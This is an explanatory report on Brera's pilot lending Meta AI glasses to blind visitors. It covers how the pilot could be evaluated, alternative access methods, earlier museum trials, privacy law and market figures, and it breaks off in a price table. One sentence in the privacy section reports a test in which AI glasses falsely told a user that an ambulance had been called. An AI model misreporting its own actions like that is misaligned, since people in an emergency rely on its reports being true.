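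The museum could answer much of this with an experiment lasting less than a week. Every participant would hear certified descriptions through the glasses, on a phone, and with a human guide. The guide would lead the way and start Ferradini's recording instead of reading the text aloud. Otherwise participants might prefer the guide only because they prefer a live voice. The Tokyo results have a similar problem, because they don't separate the effect of the buttons from that of the synthetic narrator. Questions to Meta AI would need a separate test, because no two visitors would hear the same answers.

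People can hear a painting described for the first time only once, so each method needs its own paintings. Six of the eight would be enough, grouped into pairs in the order in which they hang. The museum would then divide the participants into six equal groups:

| Group | First two paintings | Next two | Last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Glasses | Phone | Guide |
| 2 | Glasses | Guide | Phone |
| 3 | Phone | Glasses | Guide |
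| 4 | Phone | Guide | Glasses |
| 5 | Guide | Glasses | Phone |
| 6 | Guide | Phone | Glasses |

Each method appears twice in every column, so a memorable painting or tiredness at the end of the route will affect all three methods about equally. Gogate, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Smart Vision Glasses*, also had the same people try both a white cane alone and a cane with audio glasses. They were right to keep the cane in both, because the comparison should measure how much the glasses add to the aids people already use.

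An observer would count failed and wrong recognitions, and time how long each visitor waits between reaching a painting and hearing the description start. The observer would also note each time a visitor needed someone's help, such as to move a step to the left or find a button. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), another survey of smart glasses, recommends measures of this kind, including effort and recovery from errors. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) proposes judging assistive glasses by whether they increase independence without adding new burdens. At Brera, those burdens could include learning the touch strip and managing two devices instead of one.

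The museum could test recall with the grid used in the descriptions. After each pair of paintings, participants would place small tokens for the figures on a board with nine raised squares. For the *Supper at Emmaus*, the token for Jesus belongs in the middle square, and the innkeeper's belongs in that square or the one just above it. The person scoring the boards should not know which method the participant used.

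Enjoyment is harder to measure, because people tend to rate new museum technology very highly. Both Tokyo guides scored 7 out of 7, so the ratings don't show which one participants enjoyed more. The museum should also ask participants which method they would choose next time.

Thirty participants would make this a much stronger test than the museum studies so far. In Tokyo, four people preferred the automatic guide and three preferred the one with buttons, too even a split to show a general preference. If 30 people chose between the glasses and the phone at random, a split of 21 to 9 or wider would occur only about 4% of the time, so the museum could take such a result seriously. The test would be less able to detect rare failures. It would include 60 recognitions with the glasses, and even if all of them succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%.

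The choice of participants matters as much as their number. The Tokyo study was open only to people who were good with the iPhone's screen reader, and the Warhol participants were also experienced iPhone users. Older people who lost their sight late and never learned to use a screen reader might gain the most from glasses that need a single touch, but we can't learn anything about them from either study. Brera should recruit some of them, as well as people who don't belong to the associations that helped build the project. It should also report separate results for people who were born blind, those who lost their sight later and those with low vision, although ten in each group would be enough to detect only large differences.

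Everyone would need some practice before using the glasses. A course in Italian-speaking Switzerland has devoted at least two lessons to smart glasses and AI, according to TicinoNews' *Occhiali Meta, un aiuto concreto per ciechi e ipovedenti* (2026). A visitor to Brera may have only a few minutes at the desk.

Ten pairs of glasses are more than enough for this test. Two descriptions take about 13 minutes and the recall task perhaps five, so a participant could try all three methods in roughly an hour and a half, including walking time. Each participant wears the glasses for a third of that time. The museum is more likely to run short of observers than of glasses. With five observers and two sessions a day, it could test 30 people in three days.

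The museum could use the same ten pairs to collect the missing figures on failures during ordinary visits. If visitors borrowed five pairs a day, six days a week, and each heard all eight descriptions, the museum would record 240 recognitions a week. Within a month it would know which paintings the glasses most often miss. Counting how many people book a second visit would take longer, but it would be the best check on whether the appeal lasts once the glasses are no longer new.

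## How else do museums open paintings to blind visitors, and was Brera first?

Blind visitors can learn about a painting by listening to a guide or a recording, touching a relief, or smelling a scented label. Brera had tried all of these before it lent out AI glasses. Some museums also pay for trained sighted people to describe what a visitor's camera shows.

| Method | What it conveys | Main cost to the museum | Help the visitor needs |
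|---|---|---|---|
| Guide who describes | Layout, colour, story, answers to questions | Staff time for every visit | A guide throughout, usually booked ahead |
| Recording on a phone or tablet | Layout, colour and story, in a fixed order | One text and one recording per painting | Someone to find the painting, and sometimes the track |
| Relief or tactile panel | Shapes and positions | One custom-made object per painting | Someone to find the stand, and often to guide the hands |
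| Scented label | One smell from the scene | A fragrance and its refills | Someone to find it and read the caption |
| Live video agent | Whatever the visitor asks about | A subscription | A cane or guide dog, and a phone or glasses |
| Brera's AI glasses | The same as the recording, plus AI answers | Glasses, and staff to lend them | A companion, for now |

### Describing in person or by video

At the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, guides describe art aloud in detail on free "verbal imaging" tours, according to *Visiting the Met With Visual Impairment*, a post on Veroniiiica's personal blog. A guide can notice that a listener is confused and try different words. Blind and partially sighted visitors of any age can also handle sculptures and other objects there, alone or in a group. They have to register for both by phone or email, so neither suits someone who decides to visit that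 day.

Brera has held live DescriVedendo sessions, including the nine in March 2018, but its accessibility page lists no regular guided visit for blind people. The free guided visit it advertised for November 2024 was in Italian Sign Language.

Aira, an American company, offers a paid counterpart to Be My Eyes, with trained agents in place of volunteers. A museum signs an agreement, pays a subscription fee and tells the company which area to cover, according to Aira (2024). The company then sets up a "geofence", a boundary detected using the phone's location, and sends the museum a monthly usage report. Visitors inside the boundary call for free. The Natural History Museum of Utah's *Aira Explorer App* page advertises the service for describing, reading and guiding. An agent can therefore help visitors with the exhibits and also with walking between them, where a recording is of limited help.

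### Brera's tablets

The museum has four tablets, donated by some of Milan's Lions clubs, which visitors can borrow for free from the information desk. The notice announcing them, Ministero della Cultura's *GUIDA in LIS I 10 Capolavori* (2024), lists a map, high-definition images of the main works and seven DescriVedendo descriptions.

Unlike the glasses, the tablets let partially sighted visitors enlarge a detail while they listen to the description. The tablets offer visitors with no sight little advantage over their own phones, which are lighter and already have the right settings.

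### Reliefs, raised print and scent

A relief follows the outlines of a painting and raises nearer things higher. In a relief of the *Supper at Emmaus*, the disciple with his back to us would stand out furthest and the innkeeper much less. Because a whole room has to fit into a few centimetres of depth, visitors can feel the order of the figures but not the true distances between them. Overlaps also need explaining, because people who have never seen a picture may not guess that the table continues behind the disciple when they feel it stop at his body.

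Two of the three reliefs at the Pinacoteca di Brera have DescriVedendo recordings, probably those of the Caravaggio and the Hayez, which hang in rooms 28 and 38. A visitor can listen to an explanation of the overlaps and check what "leaning forward" means by feeling the angle of a back on the relief.

Resin feels the same whether it represents skin, bread or cloth. The museum at the Gateway Arch in St Louis addressed a similar problem by placing real fur beside a metal model of a buffalo, according to the American Alliance of Museums' *Out of Sight* (2024). Brera could cheaply place a square of linen beside the relief of a tablecloth.

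Each relief takes a craftsman's work and serves one painting in one place. *Supporting a Crowd-powered Accessible Online Art Gallery for People with Visual Impairments* (2021) lists the need for custom-made objects as one of the limits of tactile art, and proposes that people explore pictures on their own touchscreens instead. But a flat screen has no raised edges to follow, so users depend on sound to know what is under their finger.

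Glasses and reliefs would work well together because a visitor listening through the glasses has both hands free to follow the shapes. DescriVedendo's nine sectors could be used to guide the visitor's hands across the relief. None of the launch reports mentions combining the two, although the museum already has everything it would need to do so.

The museum says on its accessibility page that it offers no touch tours, which is compatible with having these reliefs. A touch tour normally means a guided session in which visitors handle objects, while the reliefs stand in the rooms for anyone to use. The page may also be out of date, since it lists only six DescriVedendo paintings, while the tablets cover seven and the glasses eight. According to the museum's pages, a blind visitor in late 2026 can expect to use the reliefs, recordings and scented labels without booking, but would need to book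 the glasses. The notice about the tablets is two years old, so it would be sensible to phone before relying on one.

#### The panels at the Museo Poldi Pezzoli

The Museo Poldi Pezzoli, ten minutes' walk from Brera, has panels that combine several methods. Each has a high-definition colour image of the painting, a raised version to touch, text in easily legible type, braille, and a QR code that opens an audio description in Italian or English. The museum introduced the panels for a 2024 exhibition that reunited an altarpiece by Piero della Francesca. The nonprofit Tactile Vision made them, with support from Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, Italy's state-controlled investment bank.

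Combining a colour image with a raised one suits people who visit together. A partially sighted woman can look closely at the colours while her blind husband feels the raised image, and a sighted friend can see what he is touching and answer his questions about it.

According to the Museo Poldi Pezzoli's *Oltre lo sguardo*, the museum's mediators trained for three days in March 2024, tried out the panels with blind people two days later, and used them with visitors to the exhibition in April and May. The museum does not report what the testers thought. Its project was called *Oltre lo sguardo* ("beyond the gaze") more than two years before Brera used the same words for the glasses.

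#### Scented labels

Each of Brera's scented labels has a short caption with a diffuser in the middle that gives off a fragrance represented in the painting. The museum made the labels with the perfumer Lorenzo Villoresi and intends them for all visitors, according to Pinacoteca di Brera's *Olfactory labels* page. A smell can bring one object vividly to mind, and a blind visitor perceives it just as a sighted one does. But it doesn't convey where the object is, how large it is or who is holding it. Visitors who can't read the caption also need someone to tell them which painting they are smelling. The labels therefore work best alongside a description.

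### What the law requires

Article 30 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities comes closest to a duty to describe paintings. It obliges states to take "all appropriate measures" so that disabled people can enjoy cultural materials in accessible formats and have access to places such as museums. Italy ratified the convention in 2009. Because the duty falls on the state, it applies more directly to Brera, a state museum, than to a private collection. But the article sets no number of works and prescribes no method, so it provides no way to judge whether eight described paintings are enough.

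Italian law applies to exhibits in general terms. Under Article 6 of the 2004 code on cultural heritage, promoting that heritage includes giving the public, expressly including disabled people, the best conditions for using and enjoying it. Law 67 of 2006 prohibits apparently neutral practices that put disabled people at a disadvantage, and lets them take a case to a civil court. A blind visitor could argue that providing only printed labels is such a practice, but it is hard to predict whether a judge would order the museum to describe a particular picture.

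EU rules are more precise but mostly concern things other than paintings. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, covers listed products and services, including smartphones, e-books and online sales. It may cover a museum's online ticket shop, but not its paintings. A 2016 directive covers public bodies' websites and mobile apps, but exempts some reproductions of heritage items that can't be made fully accessible. It should therefore apply to Brera's website and the Grande Brera app. An unlabelled pause button in that app would be a clearer breach of EU law than a painting in the gallery without a description.

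In a University of Padua thesis, Cunial argues that museums should go beyond compliance and treat access as part of their mission. The rules specify so little about exhibits that most of what Brera offers blind visitors already exceeds what a court could easily enforce.

### Museum glasses before Brera

Crespi told il Giornale "siamo i primi" ("we are the first") and added that he would like to be able to say so for a long time. He then said "joking aside" and offered to help other museums, so he may not have meant the claim very strictly. The newspaper more cautiously places the project among the first museum trials of its kind in the world. Whether Brera was first depends on what counts as the same kind of trial, which neither Crespi nor the newspaper specifies.

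Museums have been trying out camera glasses since 2013. Google Glass, which went to its first users that year, put a camera and a small screen on a spectacle frame. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Manchester Art Gallery Google Glass* page dates the university's project to September 2013 and calls it the first in Europe to use the device in an art gallery. According to The Independent, the wearer photographed George Stubbs's *Cheetah and Stag with Two Indians*, the software recognised the painting, and the wearer received the information from the wall label and optional audio about Stubbs. The Brera glasses follow almost the same sequence thirteen years later.

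The Museums Association's *Museums explore potential of Google Glass* (2014) reports that the Manchester system recognised three paintings by July 2014. The gallery's staff planned to add more. The American Alliance of Museums' *Looking Through the (Google) Glass* mentions six further paintings after the Stubbs, which would have made seven, one fewer than Brera has now. The testers ranged from art students to senior citizens, but the accounts of the trial don't mention blind people, and the content would not have suited them because a wall label assumes that its reader can see the picture.

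The de Young museum in San Francisco also prepared a Google Glass tour for a Keith Haring exhibition. Digital Commerce 360 describes the tour as an option for visitors who owned the device.

#### The Smithsonian

The strongest earlier example for blind visitors comes from the Smithsonian museums in Washington, which began to offer Aira in March 2019. Visitors could connect to an agent through a phone or Aira's own camera glasses. The agent described what the camera showed and could add descriptions by museum staff, according to Technical.ly's *Smithsonian museum visitors in DC who are visually impaired can benefit* (2019). Each call could last 30 minutes, and visitors could then call again.

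The Kojo Nnamdi Show (2019), a Washington radio programme, followed a man named Frye who used his smart glasses to talk to an agent in San Diego. So more than seven years before Sensing Art, a blind visitor could use camera glasses to hear a museum's own description of the exhibit in front of them.

The agents were trained not to share their opinions. They should think "like a pair of eyes, not a brain", the company told Washington City Paper for *Smithsonian Debuts New Aira Accessibility Technology for Blind Patrons*. DescriVedendo's validators are similarly told to set meaning aside.

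Although the Smithsonian paid for the calls, visitors who wanted to use glasses had to buy their own, as Washington City Paper explains, so most people presumably held up a phone. A person also had to recognise the exhibit every time.

#### Other trials for people with sight loss

On 17 July and 21 August 2025, the Orlando Museum of Art let visitors with vision loss use eSight headsets for free, according to ClickOrlando's *Orlando Museum of Art offers devices to make art more accessible* (2025). The headset films what is in front of the wearer and shows an enhanced picture on screens close to the eyes. It can greatly help people who have some usable sight, but it doesn't help those who have none. Brera was therefore not the first art museum to lend camera eyewear to partially sighted people, although the Orlando headsets did not describe anything.

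By 2024, the Tokyo guides that Wang and colleagues tested combined automatic recognition with spoken descriptions for blind visitors. They used a phone instead of glasses, though, and described science exhibits.

Blind people who own AI glasses can use them without waiting for a museum to offer its own. Envision's *The Guide To Exploring Accessible Museums Around The World* includes an entry for "Any Museum", because wearers of the company's glasses can have the AI describe the art around them. The entry is an advertisement, but Ray-Ban Meta glasses have the same basic function. A blind owner of either could have walked into Brera before October 2026 and asked about the Mantegna, though an AI model would have answered without using certified text.

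#### AI glasses for the general public

Meta had lent glasses to visitors at an art event ten months before Brera. Visitors to Es Devlin's *Library of Us* in Miami Beach, open from 2 to 7 December 2025, sat at a long table around a rotating bookshelf with 2,500 books. They could borrow Ray-Ban Meta glasses from a kiosk to translate passages and conversations between English and Spanish, according to Meta's announcement, *Making Culture More Accessible at Art Basel Miami Beach 2025* (Jaloza, 2025). For a second installation nearby, Meta supplied glasses with a display in the lens that gave information about what the wearer was looking at. "Accessible" in the title refers to language. The announcement does not mention blind visitors, and reading along with a book or a screen is of little use to them.

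Chinese museums then brought AI glasses to ordinary sightseeing. The China Art Museum in Shanghai planned to use Alibaba's Qwen glasses for an exhibition of Italian Renaissance painting that opened on 28 April, apparently in 2026. The glasses can provide background information when a visitor pauses in front of a picture, according to Alibaba Cloud's *China Art Museum explores AI guided viewing with Alibaba’s Qwen AI glasses*. Rokid glasses being piloted at Tianyi Pavilion, a historic site in Ningbo, automatically play commentary as visitors move between areas, according to China Daily's *AI glasses bring smart tour experiences to Tianyi Pavilion* (August 2026). Neither account mentions blind visitors.

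### What was new in Milan

The main precedents each lack at least one part of what Brera does:

| Venue and year | Made for blind or partially sighted visitors | Venue or partner supplied the eyewear | Software recognised the work | What the wearer received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Art Gallery, 2013–14 | No | Yes, to testers | Yes | Label text and audio |
| Smithsonian, 2019 | Yes | No | No, a person did | Live description, with staff-written texts |
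| Orlando Museum of Art, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | An enhanced image |
| *Library of Us*, Miami Beach, 2025 | No | Yes | Not for the translation | Translation |
| China Art Museum, 2026 | No | Probably | Yes | Background information |
| Pinacoteca di Brera, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recorded descriptions written for blind listeners |

Searches in early December 2026 found no earlier museum that lent out glasses whose software recognised paintings and played descriptions written for blind visitors. On that narrow definition, Crespi is probably right. But the searches could easily have missed a small trial covered only by a local newspaper, so il Giornale's "among the first" is safer. Brera was clearly not the first museum to use smart glasses, to recognise paintings through them, or to use them to give blind visitors a description.

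The new combination has a practical advantage over the Smithsonian's. With Aira, an agent has to stay on the line for as long as the visitor wants to listen, and the museum pays for the service. At Brera, software picks the recording, and playing it for each additional visitor costs almost nothing. But the Smithsonian's visitors got more help, because the agent who described the exhibit could also answer questions about it and direct them to the next room.

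## What happens to the images and voices the glasses capture?

Where the images and voices go depends on which kind of help the visitor uses. A photo taken to recognise a painting may never leave the phone. A spoken question goes to Meta, sometimes with a photo, and a Be My Eyes call shows live video to a stranger. Meta's general policies cover only part of this, and the launch coverage of Sensing Art does not explain how the museum has set up its shared glasses.

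| | Photo to recognise a painting | Question to Meta AI | Be My Eyes call |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the glasses | At least one photo | Voice, background sound, sometimes a photo | Live video and sound |
| Who receives it | The phone, possibly also a server | Meta | Be My Eyes and a volunteer |
| How long they keep it | Unknown | Voice: up to a year. Photos: unclear | Unknown |
| Can people review it? | Unknown | Yes | The volunteer watches live; later review unknown |
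| Can it train AI? | Unknown | Yes | Possibly |

### The photo of the painting

If the museum's own app compares the photo with its eight references on the phone, the app can delete the photo a second later. Meta told Gizmodo that photos shared with another company's product fall under that product's policies, so the museum would set the rules in this case. If Meta supplied the recognition program, the photo might go to Meta's servers.

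The photo usually shows more than the painting, so anyone standing beside a small work such as the Mantegna could be recognisable in it.

The touch that starts recognition might also start a voice recording by accident. According to Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), pressing and holding the touch strip activates Meta AI if the owner has chosen that setting. A first-time visitor feeling for the strip could easily hold it too long. Meta also stores accidental recordings, but deletes them within 90 days of detecting the mistake.

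### Questions to Meta AI

When a visitor speaks to Meta AI, Meta records the words and any background sound and makes a transcript. By default, it keeps the recording and transcript for up to a year to improve its products, including its speech recognition. Trained reviewers listen to some of the recordings after Meta has changed the pitch of the voice. Meta says in the Indian version of the notice that the reviewers include outside vendors as well as employees.

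Changing the pitch doesn't hide what someone says. A visitor who asks where to stand "because I only see out of the edge of my left eye" has given Meta health information, which EU law protects more strictly than most personal data. Users can delete recordings in the Meta AI app. People in the EU can also stop Meta from storing their voice recordings in the first place, an option that Americans have lost, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*

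Meta told Gizmodo that it doesn't train AI on photos that stay in the wearer's camera roll, but it can train on a picture once the wearer asks Meta AI about it (MacRumors, 2025). PC Gamer's *Meta will use pictures and voice recorded* quoted the company saying the same when the feature worked only in the United States and Canada. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would also train its models on EU users' exchanges with Meta AI unless they objected. It is less clear how long Meta keeps the pictures, because the one-year limit in its voice notice covers only recordings and transcripts.

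Patrick De Santis, who runs a course on the glasses for blind people in Lugano, told TicinoNews that when a user says "look", the assistant describes the view without saving it among the user's images. An AI model still has to process the picture to describe it, so Meta may still receive it.

People may see these pictures as well. ExchangeWire (2026), a trade publication about online advertising, describes reports that contractors who helped train Meta's AI had reviewed footage of people undressing. It mockingly sums up Meta's reply as "It's in the T&C." In June 2026 the G7 data protection authorities (2026) noted a growing number of reports of this kind. A blind visitor might ask Meta AI to find the taps in the museum's toilets as well as to describe the Raphael, and the pictures taken in the toilets could be embarrassing.

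### Calls to a volunteer

A Be My Eyes volunteer sees whatever the glasses point at, including other visitors. The volunteer is usually at home with a phone, so the museum can't stop them from photographing the screen.

The accounts of Sensing Art don't explain whether Be My Eyes records calls from the museum or how long it would keep them. In late 2024 the company announced that it would give Microsoft video from its service to help train AI models. It would remove account details and let users opt out, but the video could still show the faces of passers-by. It is unclear whether the arrangement includes calls from glasses.

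### Whose account do visitors use?

Owners set up Ray-Ban Meta glasses in Meta's phone app with an account. The launch reports don't mention whose account the borrowed glasses use.

With a museum account, visitors would not have to sign up for anything. But their questions would be saved in the same history as other borrowers' questions, which staff could open, and visitors would have to ask the museum to delete a recording. With a personal account, visitors would control their own history, but Meta could link the visit to a named person. Anyone without an account would have to accept Meta's terms at the desk, probably using a screen reader.

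EU law treats consent as valid only if people are free to refuse. A visitor who refuses Meta's terms would lose the AI answers and the convenience of the glasses, but would still have the descriptions. The museum should explain this before anyone signs up.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Under the EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), the wearer, the manufacturer and the provider of an AI service can each be a controller, alone or jointly. Wearers acting for purely personal reasons are exempt, and this exemption probably covers most visitors to Brera. The museum is not exempt, because it chose the glasses and lends them as a public service. It is probably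 a controller, perhaps jointly with Meta.

A data controller has to tell people what happens to their data. Two searches in early December 2026 found no privacy notice from Brera about the glasses. Visitors may receive a notice when they book or collect the glasses, but an accessible web page would let them read it at home, at their own speed.

### Other visitors and staff

People near the wearer have not agreed to any terms and may not realise that the glasses have a camera. Meta's main response is a small white light on the frame that blinks when the glasses take a photo or video.

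Many people don't know what the light means. In a study by HateAid, a German organisation that campaigns against digital violence, 61% of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones (cited in Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*). HateAid is taking legal action against the makers, so it has an interest in the result, but the Dutch data protection authority has also concluded that such lights don't inform people well enough.

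The light shows only that the camera is working, so even someone who understands it can't tell whether the glasses are checking the title of a painting or sending video to a volunteer. Because the light is for photos and video, it doesn't warn a companion that the microphones are picking up their voice when the wearer asks Meta AI a question. It is also useless to blind bystanders, who will be more common than usual around these glasses.

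According to Radiocor's *Essilux*, the makers argue that the light starts blinking as soon as a recording begins. Ramona Pop of Vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, replied that a light a few millimetres across is not enough. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that people who do notice it still have to walk up to the wearer and ask them to delete the picture. At Brera the glasses are borrowed, so the wearer may not know how to delete a picture or whether it still exists.

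Room attendants would appear in far more pictures than any visitor. With five full tours a day, six days a week, the glasses would take at least 60 photos a week in room 24, which has two of the eight paintings. The EDPB warns that smart glasses at work can raise concerns about monitoring employees, and Italian labour law restricts equipment that makes such monitoring possible. There is little to worry about if the app deletes each photo immediately, but if someone stores them, the museum would have a patchy record of where its staff were standing. The EDPB also considers places with children especially sensitive, and school groups visit Brera regularly.

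### Disputes over Meta's glasses in Europe

Regulators have questioned the light since the first model, Ray-Ban Stories, which Facebook (now Meta) launched in September 2021. Within days, the Italian data protection authority sought answers through its Irish counterpart, which supervises the company for the whole EU because its European headquarters are in Dublin. The two authorities doubted that such a small light gave people proper notice. They asked Facebook to demonstrate that it worked and to run a public information campaign. Facebook replied that it would work with regulators to help people understand the glasses. The next model, in 2023, had a larger light.

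The objections became much more serious as the glasses spread. Meta reportedly sold over seven million pairs in 2025, according to ExchangeWire. Il Post's *Gli occhiali di Meta vendono bene ma razzolano male* (2026) reported that by July 2026 wearers were increasingly publishing videos of people who had not agreed to appear in them, a problem Meta itself had addressed. HateAid responded the following month by filing a criminal complaint against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers, according to Shanklin's *German nonprofit files criminal complaint over Meta smart glasses privacy* (2026). It also wants Germany to ban the sale of one Ray-Ban Meta model.

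On 10 September the data protection authority in Hamburg published a technical report concluding that Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without their consent. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, adds that the authority found empty database tables for faces in the Meta AI app. Reports in June had described a recognition feature that existed briefly before Meta patched the app. The Italian authority said at about the same time that it was following the matter closely, according to Torino Oggi's *Occhiali smart Meta nel mirino della Privacy, il Garante* (2026).

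The EDPB adopted its statement on 13 October, the day of the launch in Milan. The board lists help for disabled people among the uses of smart glasses, but objects that they allow "near invisible" recording because they look like ordinary eyewear. Manufacturers and AI providers can't transfer their legal duties to wearers. The statement doesn't name or bind any particular company.

The GDPR lets a company process data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The EDPB considers this "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for training AI on bystanders' images, which affects every question a visitor asks Meta AI in a crowded room. Soares reports that EU governments are backing changes to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. They also want to remove the unconditional right to object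 that the European Commission had proposed. People would then have to justify an objection, and a company could sometimes continue despite it.

The Dutch authority has given the strictest advice. In September it urged hospitals, courts and religious buildings to ban camera glasses in their house rules, according to Dagblad010's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026). Two months later it tested six unnamed models. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) describes a staged resuscitation in which one pair repeatedly told the user that an ambulance was on its way when nobody had sent one. KBY Technologies' *AI Camera Glasses* reports that the tests also found security gaps and recording lights that a wearer could hide.

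The authority then advised consumers not to buy such glasses for now. Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026) specifies that this advice concerns "general use", which may leave room for disability aids. But the authority also urges venue owners to ban the glasses. A Dutch museum that banned them without exceptions would turn away a visitor wearing the device that Brera lends out.

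On 24 November Vzbv sued Ray-Ban in Berlin for not telling buyers that using the glasses in public can break privacy law, and started proceedings against Meta over its advertising. On 26 November Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales, order changes to glasses already sold and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. The court should rule by 24 December. Its ruling would not bind an Italian museum, but Meta might prefer to change the software for all of Europe.

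*Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns* reports that EssilorLuxottica, when asked, said it works with authorities to protect privacy. A Meta spokesperson referred the reporters to that answer.

### Are the glasses any worse than a phone?

At the Lugano course in October 2026, De Santis argued that the law should cover every device with a camera, and that singling out glasses is rather pointless. Phones can also film people without their knowledge, he said, and a ban would be hard to justify when the glasses help blind people so much. He thinks wearers have to use the glasses responsibly. Euronews' *Meta smart glasses ban ignores Europe's wider surveillance threat* (2026) similarly argues that banning one product would leave other surveillance devices on sale.

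De Santis is right about the law, which already works largely as he wants. The European Commission told Eunews that the rules apply whatever the technology, so they also cover phones, which, unlike the glasses, have no recording light.

Someone filming with a phone, though, normally has to hold it up, so others can usually see it and move away or object. Glasses stay on the face whether or not they are recording. This difference matters much less in front of a Caravaggio, where many visitors may be pointing phones at the wall and nobody asks who is filming, than it does in the café or the toilets.

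Blind visitors are also unlikely to be the wearers people fear most, those who secretly film women and post the videos online. They may still capture strangers by accident more often, because they can't see who is in the frame. What happens to the images depends more on the software than on the device. A phone app that describes pictures with AI may also send them to a company's servers, while glasses that recognize images locally don't need to send anything.

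Blind and partially sighted people would lose more from a ban in some places than in others. TicinoNews describes wearers using the glasses to read a menu or the writing on a train carriage, and to call a volunteer when they lose their way in the street. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, also lists greater independence for people with impaired sight among the benefits in *Smart glasses*. Visitors would lose less from a ban inside Brera, because they can hear the same recordings on a phone in a neck pouch.

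Legislators could exempt blind users from a ban, but those users might then have to prove their disability to a shop assistant or a guard. The glasses' ordinary-looking frames spare wearers such explanations, but they also hide the camera from strangers. Soares reports that Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, acknowledged the benefits for disabled people but said that these benefits don't exempt the devices from EU law. De Santis's argument is therefore a good one against a complete ban, but it doesn't justify weak warnings or the use of bystanders' images for training.

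### What the museum could do

Brera owns the ten pairs of glasses or controls their setup, and it knows which rooms they are used in, so it can protect people in ways that Meta can't expect of millions of private owners.

| Safeguard | Whom it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise paintings on the phone and delete each photo at once | Everyone | No failed photos to study when improving the system |
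| Use a museum account, switch off voice storage and clear the history after each loan | The wearer | Staff time; visitors can't look up earlier answers |
| Answer questions about a painting from the museum's own photo and text | Bystanders | No answers about anything else in the room |
| Turn Meta AI off | Everyone | No AI answers, and perhaps no voice command for calling a volunteer |
| Have trained museum staff answer the video calls | Everyone | Someone on duty during every visit |
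| Put up notices and mark the glasses | Bystanders | Wearers become more conspicuous |

Local recognition is the obvious place to start, because the museum would lose little by it. The museum could still count failed attempts without keeping the pictures, and staff could take test photos before opening, when the rooms are empty.

Clearing a shared account works best on the same day. Meta promises in its notice to stop using deleted recordings to improve its products, but deleting a recording does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The museum should also delete the link between each visitor's name and the glasses they borrowed. Otherwise, someone could use the booking list to find out who asked each question.

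MacRumors says the best way to limit what Meta collects is to turn off Meta AI entirely. At Brera, this would remove the least reliable part of the visit and the largest flow of data to Meta. But some visitors will want to ask Meta AI questions, and they should be able to decide for themselves whether to share their data to do so. The museum has ten pairs, so it could set up a few without Meta AI and let people choose when they book.

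Notices beside the eight paintings could explain what the light means and whether anyone keeps the photos. Notices would not give visitors much choice, since they could avoid the camera only by staying away from some of the best-known works in the building. They could also make visitors uneasy. In a January 2026 survey of 2,128 French adults, reported in CNIL's *Smart glasses*, 67% thought smart glasses put privacy at risk. If the app deletes every photo within seconds, telling visitors so in the notice would reassure them far more than a general warning.

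Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, suggests bright lights, sounds or distinctive designs to make recording obvious. A bright clip on the frame would make the glasses easy to recognise, but it would also show everyone in the room that the wearer is blind or partially sighted. A click each time the camera takes a photo would draw less attention to the wearer between paintings. Blind bystanders would hear it too, and there would be about eight clicks over a whole visit.

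## What do the companies gain, and can the pilot grow?

Ten pairs of the latest Ray-Ban Meta glasses would cost about €4,500 at retail. EssilorLuxottica and Meta sell them mainly to sighted people, who use them for photos, music and calls, and visitors to Brera are unlikely to add much to those sales. If the museum lent out all ten pairs twice a day, 300 days a year, and one borrower in ten then bought a pair, the companies would sell 600 pairs for about €270,000. By comparison, EssilorLuxottica's revenue from July to September 2026 was €7.49 billion. The companies are more likely to gain a better reputation, because many people distrust the glasses' camera.

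### Sales and prices

EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables rose by 20% at constant exchange rates in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026). The category includes Nuance Audio glasses, which have built-in hearing aids, so AI glasses alone may have grown faster or more slowly. The group's traditional eyecare and medical business grew by a little over 6%.

Investors had hoped for more from the AI glasses. According to KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters report, sales of the Meta models had grown faster earlier in the year. EssilorLuxottica's shares had lost almost half their value since the company reached a record valuation of €149 billion a year before. Analysts attributed the fall partly to doubts about the AI glasses, particularly over privacy and future sales. Google was also due to launch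 AI glasses by the end of 2026.

Prices vary by model. The first Ray-Ban Meta frames designed for prescription wearers, Blayzer Optics and Scriber Optics, cost €469, according to the Italian news agency 9colonne. *Meta sfida il futuro con gli occhiali AI da 299 dollari* (Baroli, 2026) describes a cheaper range launched in June, with three models in 26 styles. In Ireland, the third generation of Ray-Ban Meta starts at €449 on Meta's page *A new generation of iconic frames*, and the cheapest Ray-Ban pair on its page *AI glasses for social connection* cost €247 in August.

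The Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB), a British charity, sells a pair for £315.83 with a year of unlimited support, according to its *Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses* page. That price is probably £379 without the 20% value-added tax, which disabled people in Britain don't pay on some aids.

Specialist devices cost several times as much. The last three prices in the table are approximate list prices from 2023 and 2024.

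| Device | Main use for a blind or partially sighted wearer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta, cheapest pair | AI answers, reading text, video calls | From €247 |
| Meta's June 2026 range | The same | From $299 |
| Ray-Ban Meta, third generation | The same | From €449 |
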